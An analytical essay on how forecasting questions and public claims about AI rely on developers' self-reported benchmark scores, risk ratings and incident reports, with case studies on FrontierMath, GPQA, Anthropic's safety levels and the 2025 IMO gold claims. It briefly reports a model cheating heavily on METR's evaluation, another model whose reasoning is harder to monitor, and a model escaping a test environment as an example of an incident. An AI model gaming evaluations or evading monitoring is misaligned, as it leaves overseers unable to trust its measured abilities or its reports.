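# Developer self-reporting as the resolution source for claims about AI progress and safety

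## What does it mean to settle a claim about AI on the developer's word?

Much of what the public knows about the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems comes from the companies that build them. These developers publish their own test scores, assess how dangerous their own models are, state or withhold how much computing power they used, and describe their own accidents. Other people rely on these statements to settle bets, choose products and write rules. On the prediction market Manifold, *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* pays out based on the best reported score on a test that OpenAI built from 20 of its own research and engineering bottlenecks. Nobody else can run the test because it uses the company's internal code and experiment records, and if no 2026 result appears, the question resolves as ambiguous.

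A resolution source is the document or body whose statement decides whether a forecast, bet or claim counts as true. For the Manifold question, that source is in effect OpenAI. The forecaster Eli Lifland has the final say and may adjust or disqualify a score if the model saw the answers in training, but has no test to run. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. Its outcome depends instead on the scores that an outside body, the Center for AI Safety, shows on its dashboard that day.

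A self-report is a statement by a developer about its own model, conduct or incidents, based on evidence that others do not hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "information asymmetries" between developers and outsiders over training data, safety problems that came up during development and the results of internal tests. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of asymmetry that affect people who need proof in a legal dispute, including the model itself, the data, the design documents, the usage logs and the analysis tools. Training a copy costs too much for most outsiders, and even full access to the model and its data would not be enough to establish how the deployed system behaves. Some of the evidence concerns models that the public never gets to use, and some consists of surveys in which a company asks its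 own staff how much AI speeds up their work.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many safety details are legitimately confidential, since publishing how a safeguard works can help someone break it. So some reliance on self-reports will probably remain, however open AI companies become.

### Five kinds of statement

Benchmark scores are the most familiar kind. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, the standard one for years, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. Lawrence Chan observed in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that people use these scores to decide which company is ahead and which model to use. Forecasters draw bigger conclusions from them. Eli Lifland's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which announced the survey behind the Manifold question, noted that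 participants had been about right on benchmark scores in 2025. Lifland wrote that, taken naively, this would put the world roughly on track for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task by 2030, the participants' median date.

A leaderboard entry is a model's place in a ranking maintained by someone other than its developer. Forecasters and buyers rely on these entries because they look independent. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative used an outside testing firm's index to resolve its question *What will the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index score for OpenAI's highest scoring model be at the end of 2025?* The developer can still influence the entry, for instance by choosing which version of a model to submit.

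Developers make their safety claims in system cards and risk reports. A system card is published with a model and gives test results and safety findings. A risk report is a periodic written argument about how dangerous the developer's models are and why the risk is acceptable. Both use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined by the developer, at which it promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, for example, is the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. Policymakers, investors, insurers and business customers rely on these documents, as do forecasters. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes a survey about AI in 2025 in which four of the eleven questions concerned the risk categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for grading dangerous abilities.

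Compute disclosures give a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Regulators need this figure when a rule applies only above a certain amount of compute, and researchers use it to track how fast the field is growing.

Incident reports describe failures, such as a model breaking out of its test environment or a leak of user data. Regulators and insurers want them, and outside evaluators use them. When METR, an organisation that tests AI models, judged whether GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, its evidence included incident reporting shared by OpenAI.

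### Harnesses and checkpoints

A score describes one version of a model in one setup, though people usually quote it as a fact about the model in general. Two technical terms cover most of what can vary.

The harness is the software, tools and instructions placed around a model while it takes a test. It sets which tools the model can reach and what it remembers between requests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the harness can change a score a lot, using a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7%. With a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, it reached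 99.9%. ARC Prize ran both tests itself, and treats the first as a measure of how models compare under the same minimal conditions and the second as a measure of how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it.

A checkpoint is one saved version of a model. Developers keep training after they have a usable model, and one product name usually covers several checkpoints, so the version tested may differ from the version released. Before GPT-5.5 launched, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation received what OpenAI called a "representative launch checkpoint", which was not necessarily identical to the released model, and another checkpoint that refused fewer requests. OpenAI also warns that the scores it reports for older models may come from later versions of those models and may not match the scores it published at launch.

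Small discrepancies like this occur even in careful testing. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 1 of 10 attempts. The card for the next model lists GPT-5.5 at 2 of 10 on what appears to be the same simulation. With so few attempts, chance alone may explain the difference, but a different checkpoint or a larger budget for the model's reasoning could also produce it.

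### How much support a claim can have

Developers' statements range from those with no support to those backed by evidence that any reader could examine, so it helps to place a claim on a rough scale.

1. Bare assertion. As State of AI relays it, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reports that Claude led 26% of the model research work it measures, up from under 1% six months earlier, and that this is speeding up development. Only Anthropic can count that work, and the claim about speed arrives without even a number.

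2. Assertion with a described method. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scores 78.05% on a test of whether it can debug 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, bugs that took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Readers learn what the test is and can judge whether it sounds sensible, but they cannot look for faults in it. OpenAI described OpenAI-Proof Q&A in similar detail, and it was OpenAI that later found some of the problems were not solvable under test conditions.

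3. Outside review of the developer's evidence. METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol belongs here. METR did run its own test, but it detected so much cheating by the model that it did not consider the result a robust measurement. According to OpenAI's summary, METR then considered other test results and the incident reporting, and judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. The judgement is METR's, but OpenAI supplied at least part of the material.

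4. Independent rerun or direct outside access. An independent rerun is the same test run again by someone outside the developer. Direct access lets an outsider run tests of its own, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed the 32-step attack in 7 of 10 attempts. Here the developer no longer controls the measurement, though it may still control which checkpoint the tester gets and on what terms.

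5. A result anyone can check. A mathematical proof written for a proof-checking program is the cleanest example. Anyone can run the checker, and it makes no difference who wrote the proof or why.

Brundage and colleagues propose a related scale for audits, with four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks with a system and takes most of what the company says at face value. At the highest, which they regard as infeasible today, an auditor could rule out deliberate deception. They expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about computing power on trust, because accounting for it properly is technically hard. Like the scale above, which grades claims rather than audits, theirs measures how much a sceptical outsider still has to take on the company's word.

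Most published scores have little support by this standard. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported anything. That party was not always the developer, but in each case there was no second party's result to compare with the first. Rerunning the tests is also hard, because 96.5% of the results, grouped by model, benchmark and metric, lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun, such as the prompt format or the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers provided none.

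### Four ways a self-report can mislead

The simplest risk is that the developer's statement is false. This seems to be uncommon for specific numbers. Chan, who was otherwise scathing about AI companies' announcements, thought outright fraud was rare and specific claims about benchmark performance were "almost always correct". But developers do make honest mistakes. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra system card on September 3, 2026, and revised the card's scores on the HealthBench benchmark on September 22 because it had misconfigured the test.

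A statement can also be true only under unusual conditions. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it reported an MMLU score of 88.7% for the model alongside lower scores for rival models. Chan pointed out that GPT-4o had worked through its answers step by step and the rivals had not. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI's caption disclosed the method for GPT-4o but did not make clear that the other models had not used it. Which conditions count as unusual depends on what the reader wants to know. A customer who will run GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's own software may learn more from the 99.9% than from the 62.7%, while someone comparing companies should prefer the lower figure.

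A developer can also choose from dozens of benchmarks and publish only the flattering results. The GPT-4o announcement included six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for its competing model, Claude 3, and Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse on the other four. This is only a suspicion, as is typical with selective reporting. Rerunning a benchmark will expose a false number, but it does little to reveal selection, because every published number may be accurate.

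Finally, the developer may have redefined the term. In the GPT-5.5 system card, "MLE-Bench" meant 30 machine-learning competitions, and a model succeeded by earning at least a bronze medal. In the GPT-5.6 card, "MLE-Bench Revised" meant 72 problems, and the score became a percentile rank against a pool of strong reference solutions. OpenAI explained the change and altered the name, but a forecaster who had bet on "the MLE-Bench score" would find that the newer card no longer reports it. Capability thresholds carry the same risk because the developer defines them and can change the definitions.

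Readers can correct for this tolerably well by assuming that companies exaggerate their capability scores, which attract customers. Companies have the opposite incentive with scores for danger, because a high one attracts scrutiny and may oblige the company to pay for safeguards or delay a release. Chan's example is OpenAI's experiment on whether GPT-4 helps people plan a biological attack. OpenAI split the task into five stages and applied a statistical correction suited to five separate questions, which raised the bar for a significant result, and it reported no significant effect. Chan argued that the stages were parts of one task and that, taken together, they did show a significant effect. Such corrections are ordinary practice when the questions are separate, so the dispute is about whether these were.

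The two kinds of score can also overlap. OpenAI can sell skill at finding security flaws to defenders, but that skill also put GPT-6 Astra over the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, after which OpenAI had to pause internal work that did not yet meet the stricter safeguards. Some statements serve no obvious commercial purpose. In the same system card, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

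## How do forecasting questions come to depend on developers' statements?

A forecasting question is only useful if people who disagree beforehand can agree on the answer afterwards. Metaculus, a large forecasting site, therefore advises question writers to ask what score the United States will get in a particular freedom index in 2050, rather than when the country will collapse. This is good advice, but writers who follow it depend on someone publishing the answer. Public bodies publish unemployment figures and election results, but information about the abilities of the newest AI models often comes from the companies that built them.

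Sometimes the dependence is harmless. The market listed as Accrue's *Claude 5 released by…?* required Anthropic to announce publicly that the model was open to everyone. Anybody can check that by trying to use the model, so the announcement was very unlikely to differ from the facts. That risk is greater for questions about what a model can do or how dangerous it is.

### Who decides the answer

Every forecasting question has resolution criteria, which define what counts as each answer. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. Only its administrators can resolve a question, and they can also cancel one as "ambiguous" or "annulled", in which case forecasters get no score. A question is ambiguous if nobody can tell what happened, perhaps because the expected source has disappeared. It is annulled if the facts are clear but the question rested on a false assumption, such as that an organisation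 would release certain information. Either could plausibly happen if a company stops disclosing information.

If Metaculus administrators judge a source named in a question to be defunct, obsolete or inadequate, they look for a functional equivalent, unless the criteria say that the question tracks only that source. For a few especially important questions, a person or panel named in advance decides.

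On Manifold, where people bet play money, the person who wrote a question usually decides how it resolves, often after arguing with traders in the comments. Manifold's staff resolve some questions. Polymarket uses real money and states in each market's rules which source will be used to resolve it. Those rules can matter more than the title, as they did in its market on the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad.

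### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran the survey mentioned earlier that included four questions on OpenAI's risk categories. According to AI Digest (2025), 421 people answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that also builds and runs AI tests, later analysed how well the respondents did. Most respondents were fairly new to the field.

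Five questions asked for the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software issues in Python | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
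| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were almost exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified, and too low for OSWorld and Cybench. But several of these outcomes needed a judgement call. The RE-Bench question specified the original seven tasks, but the 1.13 outcome comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of them. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI gave the outcome as 66.3% before correcting it. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported 71.7% for its model o3 while the survey was open. AI Digest refused to count that score because it believed the figure was the best of five attempts, while Epoch AI's table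 lists it as the score to beat.

A developer's statement can also move the forecasts themselves, as happened with FrontierMath. When OpenAI announced o3, it reported a score of about 25%, up from a previous record of 2%. People who answered before the announcement gave a median about 30 points below the eventual outcome, and those who answered afterwards gave a median about 10 points above it. Respondents were starting from a figure OpenAI had measured itself, but the question was settled by the tests of Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath and never got more than about 18.7% from o3.

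The forecasts missed by the most on Cybench, where the outcome was a score reported by the developer. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, notes that Anthropic had set up only 39 of the benchmark's 40 tasks and that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them, which gives 82%. Counting the missing task as a failure would give 80%. The difference is too small to matter here, but it could decide a bet with a cut-off at 81%.

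Respondents' forecasts of the top Cybench score were 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen of them had left and found that many had expected companies not to publish high scores, since a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. Anthropic published its score anyway. This is one company in one year, and Epoch AI also attributes the low forecasts to respondents not extrapolating the existing trend, so the case doesn't show that developers can be relied on to publish alarming results. The survey's starting figure also contributed to the error. AI Digest told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1.

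### When OpenAI rewrote its risk categories

The next four questions were about the risk level a system would be "reported by OpenAI" as having before the company added safeguards, not about how dangerous AI would become. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Category | Rise asked about | Median probability of Yes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes |
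| CBRN | Medium to High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | None, as OpenAI removed the category |
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes |

Sources disagree even about the starting levels. The table follows Epoch AI, but AI Digest's mid-year summary puts cybersecurity at Medium and CBRN at Low. Epoch AI's version must be right about cybersecurity, since nobody would ask whether a category will rise to a level it has already reached.

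In April 2025, three months after the survey closed, OpenAI replaced the framework that defined these categories. The change didn't affect two of the questions, which had already resolved because OpenAI had rated its Deep Research system Medium on cybersecurity and o3-mini Medium on autonomy under the old rules. But OpenAI stopped grading persuasion and decided to handle it through usage restrictions and investigations of misuse. Forecasts of whether AI would become dangerously persuasive therefore received no score, regardless of what the models could do by December.

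The new framework tracks biological and chemical risks but has no category for all four kinds of CBRN weapon. In mid-2025, AI Digest announced that both the persuasion and the CBRN question would resolve as ambiguous, but by the end of the year the CBRN answer had become Yes. Eli Lifland was in charge of resolution decisions and had committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason. The Yes seems defensible, since the old High level included giving people with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a CBRN weapon, and the new one is also about helping novices. But someone had to decide that the new category was close enough to the old one, and forecasters could not have known in January that the answer would depend on that decision.

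OpenAI's wording suggests that its rating of GPT-5 was a precaution rather than a finding. When it released the model in August 2025, the company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it did not express confidence that the model couldn't. *AI and Biological Risk*, a blog post that forecasts when models will cross such thresholds, quotes the statement.

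Epoch AI took the Yes resolution, which it links to GPT-5.2, as a sign that forecasters had underestimated how much AI could help non-experts build weapons. If OpenAI raised the rating because it could no longer rule the danger out, the resolution is weaker evidence for that and better evidence that forecasters underestimated OpenAI's willingness to give its own products a worse rating.

The last two questions concerned revenue and public opinion. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to report combined annualised revenues of $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The baseline for this question was also unreliable. AI Digest gave $4.7 billion for the end of 2024, using an OpenAI figure from August, while Epoch AI puts the total at about $6.4 billion. No AI company controls the source for the opinion question, a regular Gallup poll on the country's most important problem.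 Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology, and about 0.6% did.

### A test that only OpenAI can run

For the question on OpenAI-Proof Q&A in the 2026 survey, OpenAI owns both the test and the results. Under the criteria on Manifold, if the set of tasks changes, the latest official version counts. This rule was probably needed because OpenAI has already found unsolvable problems in the test, but it means the score can change while the model stays the same. A model that solves 5 of 20 problems scores 25%. If OpenAI then drops four unsolvable problems, the same model scores 31% and falls in a different answer bracket.

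The criteria also limit how much computing power the model may use, based on what the same work would cost if people did it. The resolver ranks the problems by that cost and adds up the cheapest ones, counting as many as the model solved. Each unsolved problem then adds the cost of the most expensive problem in that group. Suppose a model solves 5 of 20 problems, and the five cheapest would cost $1,000, $1,000, $2,000, $2,000 and $4,000 in wages. Those sum to $10,000, and the 15 unsolved problems add $4,000 each, so the budget is $70,000. Only OpenAI knows what its researchers' work on these problems cost or how much computing power the model used, so Lifland would have to ask the company or guess.

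Traders have spread their bets widely. The most popular bracket, 30–40%, had a 20% chance when the market was copied, while scores below 10% and from 70% to 80% had 6% each. The spread reflects doubt about both AI progress and what OpenAI will do, and the prices do not separate the two. Because the question resolves as ambiguous if OpenAI publishes nothing in 2026, traders are forecasting what the score will be if OpenAI publishes one. If the company is more likely to publish good results than bad ones, traders should bet on higher scores than they would if they were betting on the model's actual ability.

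### Anthropic's changing thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted AI systems into AI Safety Levels (ASL), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. ASL-3 meant a system that substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook, or that shows low-level autonomous abilities. ASL-4 had no definition yet, but people still bet on whether Anthropic would announce a system at that level. The criteria for Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher* quote the company's statement that the level is "not yet defined".

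In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. It said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out. Two Manifold markets had to be resolved using that statement.

Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* required the company to assert this "without hedging". Its creator was about to resolve it Yes, but decided to wait for a final determination after a trader pointed to Anthropic's caveat. Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* left the matter to the best judgement of its creator, Zvi Mowshowitz, who had promised to give Anthropic's statements a lot of weight. It resolved Yes on May 23 despite the same objection, on the reasoning that if a company has to deploy ASL-3 precautions, the model is ASL-3. Both decisions fit the questions' criteria. Months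 later, after GPT-5 had come out, *AI and Biological Risk* still listed the chance of an ASL-3 announcement by the end of the year at only 37%.

The wait is longer for questions about the next level. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) covers CBRN level 4, which Anthropic had by then defined as substantially helping a moderately well-resourced state weapons programme, for instance by designing novel weapons. Only three people had forecast, with an estimate of October 2027, and the question can stay open until 2036. A related question, Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025), covers two levels of ability at AI research and had two forecasters. Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* copies another Metaculus question. It uses the old definitions, and its answer is "as reported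 by Anthropic".

Anthropic has since reorganised its thresholds, so when the forecasting service FutureSearch took up the subject in late 2026, it had to ask about an "ASL-4-equivalent" determination. In FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, any of three newer thresholds counts (CB-2 for chemistry and biology, Cyber Tier 2, or automated AI R&D), as does the activation of equivalent safeguards. FutureSearch gave this a 78% chance before May 21, 2027. It did not count Anthropic's November 2026 statement that it had met its AI research threshold, because Anthropic did not name a model. FutureSearch lists another change in Anthropic's terminology among the risks.

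The older questions still depend on Anthropic reporting in terms it has moved away from. If it announces that a model has crossed CB-2, someone will have to decide whether that counts as CBRN level 4. Metaculus allows its administrators to replace an obsolete source, but here the source is still current and only its vocabulary has changed. The administrators could accept CB-2 as the successor or annul the question, and forecasters have to guess which they will do.

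Some question writers anticipate that a developer may change its standards or stop disclosing results. Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system* defines ASL-3 by version 1.0 of Anthropic's standard, so later revisions should not change the question's meaning. However, Anthropic has no obligation to keep assessing its models against a standard it has replaced. The question also cancels the bet if Anthropic adopts a policy against disclosing the information.

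### Two gold scores at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved the first five problems, for 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for a gold medal.

OpenAI arranged the marking of its own IMO proofs. According to its announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and settled the score by unanimous agreement. Google DeepMind had its proofs marked by the IMO's coordinators, who also mark the students' work. Chen (2025), who was a coordinator that year, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that coordinators use a marking scheme written for each problem before the exam starts. The IMO's president then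 publicly confirmed Google DeepMind's 35 points.

The official marking may not have added much assurance about the score itself. OpenAI published its proofs, and *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) argues that somebody would probably have spotted a mistake big enough to lose points. But outsiders had only OpenAI's word about the conditions, namely that the model worked without tools or internet access, kept to the time limit and was not built specially for the contest.

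The mathematician Terence Tao illustrated why such conditions matter with an imaginary team leader who bends the rules for the students. The leader might give them days instead of hours, submit only the best of six attempts, or quietly withdraw if no attempt is good enough. Students who would struggle to win bronze under normal rules might then reliably win gold. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose methods the company had not disclosed in advance. Google DeepMind's result also leaves this worry partly unanswered, because official marking of the finished proofs does not show how the model arrived at them. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the IMO had invited the company to a version of the contest in a formal proof language, which it declined, but had never offered one in ordinary language.

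The betting markets did not agree on what had happened, mostly because they had asked for different things:

- Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* simply required an AI to win gold. Its mathematics option resolved Yes, and a commenter had posted a link to Google DeepMind's official result.
- Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* resolved No on July 29. Its creator relied on MathArena, an independent evaluation in which no publicly available model came close to gold. The experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not qualify.
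- Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows the Polymarket version, with about $1 million in trades. Its title suggests an easy Yes, but its last trades priced No at 99.9 cents on the dollar. The rules named two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, and required one of them to show that an AI had won its challenge or prize.
- Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) stayed open, because neither company had released its model as open source. The estimate later stood at August 2026.

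The largest Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, grew out of a 2022 disagreement between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, who put the chance of gold by 2025 above 16%, and Paul Christiano, who put it below 8%. It would resolve Yes if either of them acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. One trader complained that the outcome depended on whether "two random people" found the test fair, and that the rule favoured Yes because only one of them had to agree. The rule did at least leave the decision to someone who did not work for the company whose AI was being judged.

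Differences like these can distort prices long before a question resolves. In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, a trader asked why the chance was 70% on Manifold but 30% on real-money markets. Another suggested that the real-money markets were probably about open-source models. Someone who read the gap as a disagreement about AI progress would have misunderstood it. Polymarket has kept the arrangement for the following year, and the rules shown in Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* list the same two sources.

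### Forecasting the fact and forecasting the statement

Metaculus distinguishes questions that track what an organisation says from questions about the truth that use a source as an acceptable approximation. Its example of the second kind is the number of COVID-19 deaths according to the US health authorities. Metaculus admits that it is often unclear which kind a question is.

In AI, the chance that something happens can differ greatly from the chance that a developer announces it. Manifold has a question on when Anthropic would first train a system that it claims is ASL-3, and a similar one, *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?*, that accepts a disclosure from any credible research institution. The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing artificial general intelligence, an AI as smart as a person,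 during the following year. That figure is partly a forecast of what OpenAI's lawyers and marketing staff would do. On Manifold, traders thought such an AI was equally likely to arise before or after 2036.

A little arithmetic makes the difference clear. The probability that a company says X is

P(says X) = P(X) × P(says X, if X is true) + P(not X) × P(says X, if X is false).

Suppose a forecaster thinks a model has a 60% chance of crossing a danger threshold. The forecaster also expects the company to report a crossing 70% of the time, and to raise its rating as a precaution 20% of the time if the model falls short. The chance of a report is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 50%. Many Cybench forecasters underestimated the chance that a company would report a crossing. With OpenAI's CBRN rating, people may have neglected the chance that the company would raise it as a precaution.

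The same gap appeared in a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) examined whether this had come true, generously reading the prediction as being about Anthropic alone. Amodei had by then more or less said that it had come true there, but Redwood Research's understanding was that it had not. If Redwood Research was right, a forecasting question that relied on Amodei's statement would have resolved yes when the correct answer was no.

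## Do developers' benchmark scores hold up when outsiders rerun the test?

Outsiders can often check a benchmark score by running the same test on the same model, whereas they could not count how much of Anthropic's code AI was writing. In the most careful comparison so far, outsiders got about the same scores as the developers on a set of science questions. Most of the large gaps on record involve tests where the model works at length with tools, or scores that a developer announced before anyone else could use the model.

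### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions, each with four possible answers. Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the published score with the score from its own run.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
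| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The standard error estimates how far Epoch AI's own score might be off by chance. For each model, Epoch AI ran a z-test, which divides the gap by the standard error:

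z = (published score − Epoch AI's score) / standard error

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen 5% of the time by chance alone. No model's gap was significant, and the largest z values were 1.0 for Llama 4 Maverick and −1.0 for Mistral Large. Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. It also found no evidence that developers had boosted their scores by asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer.

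That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the test can support. The standard errors average about 2.7 points, so a gap had to exceed about 5 points to be significant. The test would have missed inflation of that size about half the time, and would have had an 80% chance of detecting it only at about 7.5 points. The comparison therefore makes gross exaggeration unlikely, but a developer could have added 3 points to its score without much risk of Epoch AI noticing.

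Pooling the results gives a sharper answer. Mistral has to be left out, because it never published a GPQA score and Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's figure that the company had endorsed. The other seven gaps add up to 8.0 points, or 1.1 points per model. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is

√(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7²) / 7 ≈ 1.0

The average inflation is probably between −1 and 3 points. Six of the seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch AI measured, but a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance one time in eight.

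The errors may not be independent, though. If Epoch AI's testing setup suits models slightly less well than the developers' setups do, all seven gaps are too large, and averaging will not remove the error. On the other hand, the standard errors may be too big for measuring the gap between two scores. Much of the uncertainty probably comes from the small number of questions, but both sides used the same questions, so an unusually easy set would raise both scores without changing the gap. Comparing the answers question by question would be more sensitive, but Epoch AI would need the developers' individual results for that.

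### Comparisons across more benchmarks

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a broader study by Sam Donahue, used three public databases to find 194 cases in which a developer and an outside evaluator had tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 6.6 points. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

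This is much more than 1.1 points, but there are reasons to doubt the size of the gap, though less so its direction. SPAR's *How We Built This*, which describes the method, gives the example of a model that scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to an outsider. The page calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the overall mean, which cannot be right if the mean is 5.0. The distribution is skewed toward large gaps, so perhaps most pairs are close and a few very large gaps pull up the average. Donahue also used language models to match the names of models and benchmarks, and an audit of the method listed 27 problems, including a bias in which versions of a model it selected.

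### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, four months before releasing o3, OpenAI announced that the model had scored 25% on FrontierMath. Within days of the release, Epoch AI reported that o3 scored around 10%. Even Epoch AI's best result, 18.7%, was well below OpenAI's figure.

OpenAI had given some warning. According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said at the announcement that the 25% score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model could use a lot of computing power when answering. OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December that matched what Epoch AI later found, but people remembered the 25%.

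Epoch AI offered several possible explanations for the difference in scores. OpenAI may have used a better harness or more computing power. It might also have run the 180 problems in the November 2024 version of FrontierMath, while Epoch AI used 290 from a version dated February 2025. The released o3 may also have been a different checkpoint from the one OpenAI tested.

The best evidence about the checkpoint comes from ARC-AGI-1, an older set of abstract puzzles on which ARC Prize tested both versions of o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the preview scored 76%, and 88% with 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks, so ARC Prize left that score off its leaderboard.

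OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, with less computing power and extra training for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not trained the released model directly on it. These differences make it plausible that the 25% score on FrontierMath was a real result from a system that customers never got.

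The gap for OpenAI's smaller o3-mini is harder to explain this way. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath at high effort with a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11% with its own harness. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI's admission that it lacked "full insight into their methods". Outsiders who get a lower score than the developer usually lack that insight too.

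People were more suspicious of the o3 score because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI was still finalising that set after the o3 announcement. It needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before the announcement. Many of the mathematicians who had contributed problems had not known that OpenAI was involved.

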